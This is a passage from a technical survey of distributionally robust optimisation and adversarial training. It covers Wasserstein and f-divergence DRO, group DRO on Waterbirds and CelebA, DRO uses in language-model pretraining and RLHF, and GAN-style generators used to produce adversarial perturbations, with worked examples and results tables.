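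After any shift with an average cost of at most ρ, the expected loss is at most a number that can be computed from the training data, plus an allowance εₙ(t) for sampling error. Without that allowance, the bound is exact at the radius the opponent reached in training and looser elsewhere. In the example with loss 2z and γ = 5, the bound on the rise in loss is 0.4 at ρ = 0.04, which equals the true worst case. At ρ = 0.09, the bound is 0.65 and the true worst case is 0.6.

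The allowance shrinks as the number of examples grows, but it also depends on the model's complexity and can be very large for deep networks. Sinha and colleagues left it out of their plots and acknowledge that the full bound may be too loose for security-critical uses. They also give a version for a fixed set of test examples, which needs no allowance but covers only those examples. Both versions require the true value of φ_γ, so the inner problem has to be solved properly.

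### Experiments with small shifts

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ELUs. At their chosen γ, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For comparison, they trained networks with FGSM and PGD, using a radius that matched the one their method had reached. Every network had at least 99% clean accuracy. Their network made the fewest errors under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks, although they had trained it only against ℓ2 perturbations.

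The advantage mostly disappeared when they halved γ to allow larger shifts. The inner problem then stopped being strongly concave for more than 10% of the images. Compared with networks trained against large ℓ∞ perturbations, their network did better on clean images and under small attacks but worse under large ones.

They also tested the method on a reinforcement learning task, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, the opponent shifted the state that followed each action. The agents were then tested with different physical settings:

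| Environment | Steps balanced, ordinary agent | Steps balanced, robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These changes affect the whole environment rather than single inputs, which is the sort of shift DRO should handle well. However, the only comparison was with an agent that had no robust training.

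### The objection to large penalties

The main objection is that the guarantees cover only smooth networks and small shifts. Sinha and colleagues accept this, and call their method "another heuristic" when the adversary's budget is large. They argue that people who want guarantees should use smooth networks, because ReLU networks are so hard to certify. They also doubt that the usual ℓ∞ defences give much assurance against large perturbations, which can make an image unrecognisable to people anyway.

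Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. A penalty high enough to guarantee concavity keeps the perturbed points so close to the originals that training is almost the same as ERM. L_zz is also hard to compute for a deep network. For a simpler constant, which limits how fast the output can change, known upper bounds reach about a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. If the bound on L_zz were equally loose, the penalty needed to guarantee concavity would be 500,000, and the point in the one-dimensional example would move by 0.000002.

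The 98% figure from MNIST shows that a much smaller γ can be enough for concavity around most training examples, even if not everywhere. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and concavity already failed for many images after γ was halved. The objection seems right for larger perturbations and harder images, where the method has no more of a guarantee than PGD training.

### Solving the problem without concavity

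Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead try to find better attacks when the penalty for moving examples is low and the inner problem has many local maxima. They use cyclical monotonicity, the property that no exchange of destinations between examples in an optimal transport plan can lower the total squared distance.

Separate gradient ascent for each example can violate this. In one of their two-dimensional examples, it moves the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), respectively. The squared distances total 36.6. If the points exchange destinations, that total falls to 28.0 and the total loss stays the same, so the opponent's original moves covered extra squared distance without increasing the loss.

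They propose two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent, alternates between gradient ascent and reassigning each example to the best destination reached by any example in the minibatch. The second trains another network to move all the examples. This network computes the gradient of a convex function, which guarantees cyclical monotonicity.

These are their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5:

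| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gradient ascent with a penalty | 90.1% | 48.9% |
| PGD training | 90.1% | 50.3% |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% |
| Convex-function network | 91.4% | 57.7% |

The gains are large, but the new methods took 5.5 and 6.1 times as long as PGD training, and the comparison leaves out extra techniques that the strongest training recipes use. Less wasted transport may also not explain the gains, since another method in the comparison wasted about seven times as much transport as separate gradient ascent but had slightly higher AutoAttack accuracy, at 50.4%. The paper proves that multi-start particle ascent comes close to the best attack as the batch grows, but it doesn't show how large the batch must be.

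### Moving and reweighting examples together

Two recent methods let the adversary reweight the examples as well as perturb them. Both build on UDR, which Bui and colleagues introduced in 2022. UDR lets an adversarial example leave the usual ε-ball but applies a penalty when it does, and adjusts the strength of that penalty during training.

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, define the cost of turning P₀ into Q in two stages:

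cost = min over η of [ D(η ‖ P₀) + C(η, Q) ]

The opponent first reweights the examples into an intermediate distribution η, at a cost D, and then moves its mass, at a transport cost C. Both costs count towards one budget. If D is the KL divergence, each example's weight is proportional to exp(φ_γ/γ), where φ_γ is its penalised loss. With γ = 1, two equally weighted examples with penalised losses of 0.5 and 1.5 get new weights of 27% and 73%. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that are currently most vulnerable.

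Reweighting adds little computation, and its gains have been measured in experiments but are not guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.1% to 51.8% for TRADES and from 48.2% to 50.6% for MART, but only from 48.4% to 48.6% for UDR. The reweighted TRADES and MART also beat versions that used UDR's soft penalty instead of reweighting, by 1.9 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, reweighting left the clean accuracy of TRADES at 80.8%, and lowered that of MART by 0.9 points and that of UDR by 1.4. Birrell and Ebrahimi took most of the baseline results from the 2022 paper instead of rerunning those methods, so small differences in training could account for part of the gain.

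Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use reweighting to allow for sampling error. They found that Wasserstein DRO suffers from robust overfitting much as ordinary adversarial training does, and blame the difference between the training sample and the true distribution. Their opponent has two separate budgets. It first moves the examples within a Wasserstein radius, and then reweights them within a KL limit. They measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10:

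| Training method | Best epoch | Last epoch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.8 points |
| UDR | 53.2% | 46.6% | 6.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 52.0% | 48.6% | 3.4 points |

The new method loses less robustness late in training than PGD training does, but its best result is lower. PGD training is therefore slightly better with early stopping.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the robust loss on new data is no higher than their training objective at a slightly larger radius. The bound is informative only if m · ln(4/δ) is less than the number of examples times the KL limit, which is 5,000 for CIFAR-10 with their limit of 0.1. Here m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible inputs. They argue that m is manageable because natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26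 for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional space with just two balls along each dimension takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the networks in their experiments, and the evidence for the method is the measured improvement at the last epoch.

### When a lower loss means more errors

All these methods minimise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, although users mostly care about how often the answers are wrong. Le and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy only if the loss counts errors, up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition. They also prove that, at any radius, for some data, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one that is almost always wrong.

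A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are so far from any boundary that the opponent can hardly change the classifiers' outputs. One classifier gives the correct class a probability of 50.5% on every input, so it is always right, and its average loss is 0.683. Another gives the correct class a probability of 49.9% on nine inputs out of ten and 99.9% on the tenth. It is wrong 90% of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.626.

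The same mismatch exists in ordinary training and in standard adversarial training, so it is not specific to the Wasserstein distance. It matters less when the loss is low. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so a worst-case loss of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of answers are wrong. Le and colleagues compared eight trained CIFAR-10 networks with a reference network on the full test set, and point to one with both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference. Their more extreme cases with real networks each use a single, specially chosen image.

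### Guarantees for regression and for finite samples

The theory is clearest for linear regression. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that, for squared error and any p from 2 to infinity, the worst expected loss equals

max over budgets t of the average of ( |errorᵢ| + tᵢ · ‖w‖* )²

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, and the average of tᵢ^p is at most ρ^p. When p = ∞, each example can be perturbed by up to ρ, as in adversarially trained regression. When p = 2, the formula becomes (root mean squared error + ρ‖w‖*)². For ℓ∞ perturbations, this gives the square-root lasso, whose penalty can be set without knowing the noise level. When p < 2, the squared loss grows faster than the pth power of the distance moved, so the worst-case loss is infinite.

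For two examples with errors of 1 and 3, and with ρ = ‖w‖* = 1, the worst expected loss is 10 when p = ∞. When p = 2, the opponent divides the budget in proportion to the errors, giving 0.45 to the first example and 1.34 to the second, and the worst expected loss rises to 10.47.

Stefansson and colleagues also prove that the error of the fitted model shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If few inputs matter and the data meet some further conditions, it shrinks as fast as 1/n. As with the square-root lasso, users can choose the radius without knowing the noise level. The guarantees are for linear models, and the paper checks them in simulations.

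*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) covers more general models. It bounds the difference between the lowest worst-case loss achievable on n examples and the lowest achievable on the true distribution. For transport alone, the probability that this difference exceeds 2Dₙ + a in either direction is at most exp(−2a²n/β²), where β is the highest possible loss and Dₙ measures the complexity of the model class. With 50,000 examples, β = 1 and a = 0.01, this probability is at most about 0.00005, so chance variation is a minor problem and the usefulness of the bound depends on Dₙ. The results also apply to the soft penalties used in UDR and, for classification, to the reweighting of Birrell and Ebrahimi. They support those methods theoretically but include no new measurements of robustness.

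In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove central limit theorems that describe how the lowest achievable robust risk varies between training samples. For large samples, this variation is normally distributed and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. One theorem describes variation around the average result for samples of the same size, which may differ from the true risk. The other describes variation around the true risk, but requires smoothing the data distribution first. Both require a related transport problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon prove only for two classes. Their model optimises over all possible classifiers with a linear loss, so the theorems do not apply directly to a neural network trained with cross-entropy.

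## Distributionally robust optimisation by reweighting examples and groups

The opponent can also leave every input and label unchanged and choose only how much each training example counts. This is useful when a model works well on average but badly for part of the population. For example, a speech recogniser may make many more mistakes for speakers with an uncommon accent.

Ordinary training gives each of the n examples a weight of 1/n. The opponent instead chooses weights qᵢ, which are at least zero and sum to 1, to maximise the weighted loss Σ qᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. The model is trained to minimise this maximum. The weights need a further limit, because otherwise the opponent would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss, which might be mislabelled.

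### Two ways to limit the weights

An f-divergence measures how far the new weights are from the original ones:

D_f = average over the examples of f(nqᵢ)

Here nqᵢ is the ratio of the new weight to the old one, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. An f-divergence ball is the uncertainty set of all weightings with D_f at most ρ. Reweighting adds no new inputs, so it protects against adversarial examples only when combined with an attack on the inputs, as in Birrell and Ebrahimi's method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for language models.

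Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α caps each weight at 1/(αn), or 1/α times its original value. The opponent gives this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights sum to 1, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 1 and 2. The average loss is 0.38, but CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.5.

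Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Nobody has to say in advance which subpopulation that is. The inner maximisation also disappears, because

CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/α) · average of max(Lᵢ − η, 0) ]

Training can therefore minimise over the model's weights and the threshold η together. Examples with losses below η have no effect.

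Suppose 90% of a population has measurements around 0, the other 10% has measurements around 10, and the task is to summarise them all with one number. Ordinary least squares gives 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR answer moves towards 5, which is equally far from both groups, even though the method doesn't use group labels.

This protection can require more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that if f(t) grows like t^1.5, the excess worst-case loss shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples instead of the usual four. With the chi-square divergence, the usual n^(−1/2) rate still holds.

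Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the computation manageable by finding the worst weights separately within each minibatch. This underestimates the worst-case loss on average, because a small batch may contain few of the hardest examples, but in their experiments the error was negligible even with batches of about ten. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the whole dataset for each update.

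### The link to variance

When the ball is small, reweighting has almost the same effect as penalising the variance of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show this for a chi-square ball of radius ρ/n:

1. Write each weight as 1/n + uᵢ. The uᵢ sum to zero, so the weighted loss is the average loss plus Σ uᵢ(Lᵢ − average loss).
2. The limit on the divergence becomes Σ uᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n².
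3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in step 1 is largest when each uᵢ is proportional to Lᵢ − average loss.

The result is

worst weighted loss = average loss + √(2ρ · variance of the loss / n)

For example, if the four losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and ρ = 0.4, the opponent changes the weights from 0.25 each to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which raises the weighted loss from 0.5 to 0.6. The formula is exact as long as it does not make any weight negative, and is otherwise an upper bound.

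A direct variance penalty is hard to minimise because it is generally not convex, even if the loss is. The worst weighted loss is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions. In Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, minimising it improved performance on rare classes but slightly reduced performance on common ones. However, a radius of ρ/n shrinks as the dataset grows, so it mainly protects against chance variation in the sample. Protecting against a real change in the population requires a fixed radius.

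### The objection of Hu and colleagues

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that f-divergence DRO with a fixed radius can produce the same classifier as ERM. Their argument uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The opponent can raise this loss only by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the amount it can move depends on how many answers are wrong, not on which ones. With CVaR at α = 0.2, an ordinary error of 4% becomes a worst-case error of 20%, and 10% becomes 50%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the worst-case error has reached 100%.

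Training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead, but this does not remove the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, DRO still leads to the best classifier for the original distribution. They also show that, for models with a single output score and finite data, any solution of the reweighted problem is a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers and does not in general reduce errors after a shift.

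Reweighting can still change the classifier when the model is too limited to fit all the data, because a steeper loss can change which mistakes the model makes. Levy and colleagues found that DRO improved on ERM for linear models on ImageNet and on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits. The objection also does not apply to regression when training and testing use the same loss.

Hu and colleagues blame the opponent's freedom to weight each example separately. They propose structured uncertainty sets, in which the user divides the data into groups and the opponent can change only the groups' weights. The groups could be classes, subcategories, or the times and places at which the data were collected. The worst-case error then depends on how the errors are divided among the groups. Suppose two classifiers both have 10% error overall on data with two equally large groups, but one has 10%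 error in each group while the other has 0% and 20%. With a limit of 0.5 on the average of (nqᵢ − 1)², the first has a worst-case error of 10%, while the second has 17%.

They tested linear models on 12 combinations of dataset and grouping, using the KL divergence. The structured method had the lowest worst-case error in 11 of them and was practically tied with ERM in the other. Weighting each example separately did worse than ERM in nine. On a small blood donation dataset, worst-case error under a change in class proportions was 62.3% for ERM and 36.7% for the structured method, but ordinary error rose from 22.4% to 33.4%.

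### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, remove the limit on the group weights and minimise the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss in g ]

Always training on the group that is currently worst can be unstable, so group DRO changes the weights gradually:

1. Give all groups equal weights.
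2. Compute the model's loss on examples from a group.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model with the loss gradient multiplied by the group's weight, then return to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.2, and the step size is 1. The multipliers are 1.11 and 3.32, so equal starting weights become about 0.25 and 0.75. If the losses stay the same, a second update changes them to 0.10 and 0.90. Once the second group's loss falls below the first's, weight starts to shift back to the first group. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, but it needs a group label for every training example.

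### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by using only the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images.

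An overparameterised network has enough weights to fit every training example. When Sagawa and colleagues trained such networks with the usual settings until they did so, group DRO gave no improvement on CelebA and only a partial one on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is test accuracy on the group where the network does worst:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
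|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

If the loss is almost zero on every training example, it is also almost zero in every group, so changing the groups' weights has hardly any effect. The network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning anything that helps it classify new ones.

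A strong ℓ2 penalty on the weights, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example. With ERM, the remaining errors are concentrated in the smallest groups, where they barely affect the average, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Under early stopping, average accuracy was one to three points lower with group DRO than with ERM.

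Models also generalise worse on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√(group size) to each group's loss, where C is a constant chosen on validation data. With the strong ℓ2 penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

### Balancing the data instead

A much simpler method is to make the groups equally large. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two ways of doing this. One draws examples from all groups equally often, and the other discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. For each method, they ran 50 combinations of training settings five times each. As well as the two image datasets, they used MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and CivilComments,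 where it detects toxic comments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

On Waterbirds, discarding examples leaves 224 training images, yet it gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Training was also about seven times faster than with group DRO and needed no extra regularisation. ERM did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where its best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7%. The wider search over training settings probably explains much of the difference, so the original comparison overstated the advantage of group DRO.

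The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO is more than eight points ahead. The misleading clue in this dataset is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in examples labelled as contradictions, but only about 7% of the training examples contain one. Balancing by discarding examples would throw away more than 95% of the data to remove a fairly weak clue. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can adjust the weights less drastically. Sagawa and colleagues had found the same pattern, with 77.7% for group DRO and 64.8% for equal sampling. Balancing is therefore a good first choice when a misleading clue dominates the data, but it does not fully replace group DRO.

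### When the groups are unknown

Group labels are often expensive, and developers may not know which groups matter. CVaR needs no group labels, but its opponent can select any hard examples, including mislabelled ones. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) restricts the opponent by setting a minimum size for the subpopulation and letting only the distribution of inputs change. The opponent then cannot select an example because of its label alone.

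Another method, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and then trains a new one with extra copies of the examples that the first one misclassified. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, its average worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, hardly better than ERM. Weighting the classes equally, which also needs no group labels, gave 76.2%.

All these experiments used group labels in the validation data to choose the training settings and stopping point. When Idrissi and colleagues chose these by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15 points for group DRO and by at least 10 for every other method. Labelling a validation set may therefore be a better use of a small budget than labelling the training set.

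### Uses in language model training

Language model developers must decide how much text from each domain, such as web pages, books or code, to include in pretraining. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes a DRO method that gives more weight to domains where the model's loss is furthest above that of a reference model. Subtracting the reference loss helps because some text is hard for any model to predict. The method updates the weights exponentially, as in group DRO, and uses their average over the run as the final mixture. The paper objects that finding a stable mixture may take a large part of the corpus, since pretraining usually uses each text only once.

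Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, train models without group labels. The models learn mathematics by sampling several answers to each problem and receiving a reward for correct ones. The training program groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and moves a problem to another group as the model improves. It gives more weight to groups with a higher average loss.

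A separate method keeps the weights equal but samples more answers for some groups, with an average of four per problem. The analysis suggests making the number of answers proportional to the square root of the gradient's variance. For two equally common groups with variances of 1 and 9, this means two answers per problem in one group and six in the other. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct on reasoning benchmarks:

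| Model | Ordinary training | Reweighted groups | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These gains are in overall performance, measured at each run's best checkpoint, and are weak evidence about performance on the worst group. In a smaller test on the MATH dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% with ordinary training to 39.6% with reweighting. A simpler version of group DRO reached 37.7%, so the new weighting rule accounts for about a third of the improvement.

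Other work reweights groups of people. Developers often train language models on annotators' choices between two responses, and a model trained this way can do well on average but poorly for a minority. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a group-robust version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on such choices. It reports that the method narrowed the gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served demographic groups by 34% and left the average win rate unchanged. Some of that narrowing may have come from higher loss for the best-served group, so the 34% does not measure how much the worst-served group gained.

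A related method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model for whichever group is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes it as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences. In DPO, *TPO* (2026) lets the opponent change the distribution of prompts and treat some recorded preferences as reversed, as well as choose the group weights.

*DARC* (2026) applies the chi-square ball after training, when the model chooses between candidate responses. It scores each response by its average rating minus a multiple of the ratings' standard deviation, the same form as the variance penalty above. With a multiple of 0.5, a response with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30 scores 0.55. The model would instead choose a less divisive response with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which scores 0.60.

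## Generative adversarial training: two networks as opponents

In most of the methods above, the opponent is a calculation that starts again for each minibatch or carries over only a few numbers, such as group weights. The opponent can also be a neural network that learns alongside the model, and two lines of research use this arrangement. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the aim is a generator whose samples look real, and developers can usually discard the other network after training. Adversarial training with a generator instead aims to produce a robust classifier and uses the generator only to supply perturbations.

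### Generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D receives a sample x and outputs D(x), the probability that x is real. The two networks train on one objective:

min over G of max over D of [ average of ln D(x) over real data + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over random z ]

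The discriminator raises this value by giving real samples a high probability and generated ones a low probability. The generator can change only the second term. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that the generator never has direct access to real images. The generator learns only from gradients that pass back through the discriminator.

Let p_data(x) and p_g(x) be the densities of real and generated samples at x. The discriminator's output at x then contributes p_data(x) · ln D(x) + p_g(x) · ln(1 − D(x)) to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

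D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image is four times as likely in the real data as in the generator's output, D* is 0.8. Putting D* back into the objective gives

value = −ln 4 + 2 · JS(p_data, p_g)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. The best generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the optimal discriminator then outputs ½ for every input.

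For example, suppose the real data are fair coin tosses and the generator produces heads 80% of the time. The optimal discriminator D* outputs 0.38 for heads and 0.71 for tails. The value of the game is −1.28, compared with −1.39 for a perfect generator, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.05.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution, p_g, converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update. Like Danskin's theorem, the proof finds the gradient of a maximum by differentiating with the maximiser held fixed. But it assumes that each update changes p_g directly, whereas real training changes the generator network's weights. Fully optimising the discriminator each time would also take too much computation and cause overfitting, so their experiments used one discriminator step per generator step.

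Goodfellow and colleagues also had to change the generator's loss. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises generated samples, so ln(1 − D) is almost flat. If D is 0.01, the slope of ln(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score has a size of only 0.01, while the slope of ln D is 0.99. They therefore trained the generator to maximise ln D(G(z)), which has the same solution but gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

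### Mode collapse and the Wasserstein variant

Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing the single most convincing sample for every z. If it trains too long between discriminator updates, it can end up producing very few distinct samples. This failure is called mode collapse, where a mode is a peak of the data distribution. A generator trained on MNIST might produce only 1s, then switch to 7s once the discriminator learns to reject 1s, and never cover all ten digits.

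The Jensen–Shannon divergence has another weakness. Suppose every real sample is at 0 and the generator always outputs a. The divergence is ln 2 whether a is 0.1 or 100, so it provides no gradient for moving a towards 0. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is |a|, which shrinks as a approaches 0.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues built the Wasserstein GAN on this idea in 2017. It replaces the discriminator with a critic h, which gives each sample a score instead of a probability. The score may not change faster than the distance between samples, so its slope is at most 1. The distance is then

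W₁(p_data, p_g) = max over h of [ average of h on real data − average of h on generated samples ]

In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the transport cost used in Wasserstein DRO. The critic can train close to its optimum and still give the generator a useful gradient, which makes mode collapse less likely but does not rule it out. Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping its weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient with respect to its input, to make training more stable.

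### Why these games are hard to train

Gradient steps can fail even on a very simple game, such as min over x, max over y of xy. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

The new squared distance from the solution is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, it grows by 1% per step, so the distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. A smaller η slows the spiral but does not reverse it, because each step is at right angles to the line to the solution.

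Several remedies change the updates:

- If the players alternate, so that y responds to the new x, the pair circles the solution without escaping or converging.
- The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. With η = 0.1, this reduces the distance to about 61% of its original value in 100 steps.
- A penalty of (γ/2)x² on the first player pulls x towards zero. With simultaneous steps, the pair spirals inwards if γ is larger than η (and both are small).

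Another option is to solve the opponent's problem again before every step. If y must stay between −1 and 1, the best response turns the game into minimising |x|, and x moves towards zero by η per step until it is less than η away. Ordinary adversarial training does roughly this, because PGD searches for a new perturbation after each weight update. A learned opponent starts each update from its previous weights, so it can lag behind a changing classifier.

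### Networks that produce perturbations

FGSM turns an input gradient into a perturbation by taking the gradient's sign. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) replaced this fixed rule with a small network, the generator. It receives the gradient of the correct class's probability and outputs a perturbation meant to lower that probability. A penalty on the perturbation's squared size keeps it small. The generator and the classifier alternate single updates, and the classifier trains equally on clean and perturbed images.

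On CIFAR-10, this method raised clean accuracy from 77.5% to 80.3%, compared with 78.1% for FGSM training. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 44.3% to 50.4%. The classifier was deliberately small, which left more room for improvement, and training took three to four times as long as with fast gradient attacks. Lee and colleagues tested robustness only against one-step attacks. FGSM-trained networks can fail badly under PGD, so these results are better evidence of regularisation than of robustness.

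*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents AdvGAN, an attack on an already trained classifier. Its generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation. The generator's loss has three parts: one rewards fooling the classifier, one penalises large perturbations, and one comes from a discriminator that compares perturbed images with real ones. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. In a study with larger photographs, people chose the perturbed image as the more realistic of a pair 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

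After training, AdvGAN needs only one pass through the generator per image and no access to the classifier. It produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM. AdvGAN's time excludes training the generator. Xiao and colleagues did not time PGD, which would be slower than FGSM because it takes more steps.

AdvGAN also reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST network to 88.9%, compared with about 93.7% for PGD. Mądry and colleagues' own strongest attack had already reduced their MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3%, so the result shows that a generator can match a thorough search on one fixed network, but it is little evidence that the generator is stronger.

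Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator and a classifier together from scratch. The generator takes the image as input, but not the classifier's gradients, and its last layer keeps every pixel change within ε. The classifier tended to overpower the generator, and training could settle at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more gradient steps would have made it stronger. Wang and Yu therefore took five generator steps for every classifier step on each minibatch. They also added a penalty on the size of the generator's gradient to the classifier's loss, which in the xy game amounts to the (γ/2)x² penalty above. They report robustness similar to that of PGD training under black-box attacks, which are a weaker test than white-box attacks.

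Giving the generator gradients seems to matter. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe one attacker that sees only the image, one that also sees the input gradient, and one that uses two gradients in succession, like a learned two-step PGD. They report better robustness than PGD training in less time, but a later group could not reproduce this, as described below.

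### A distribution of perturbations for each input

PGD with random restarts can keep finding similar perturbations, and *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) gives this lack of diversity as a reason for using generative models. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, let the opponent choose a whole distribution p of perturbations for each input:

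max over p of [ average loss under p + λ · entropy of p ]

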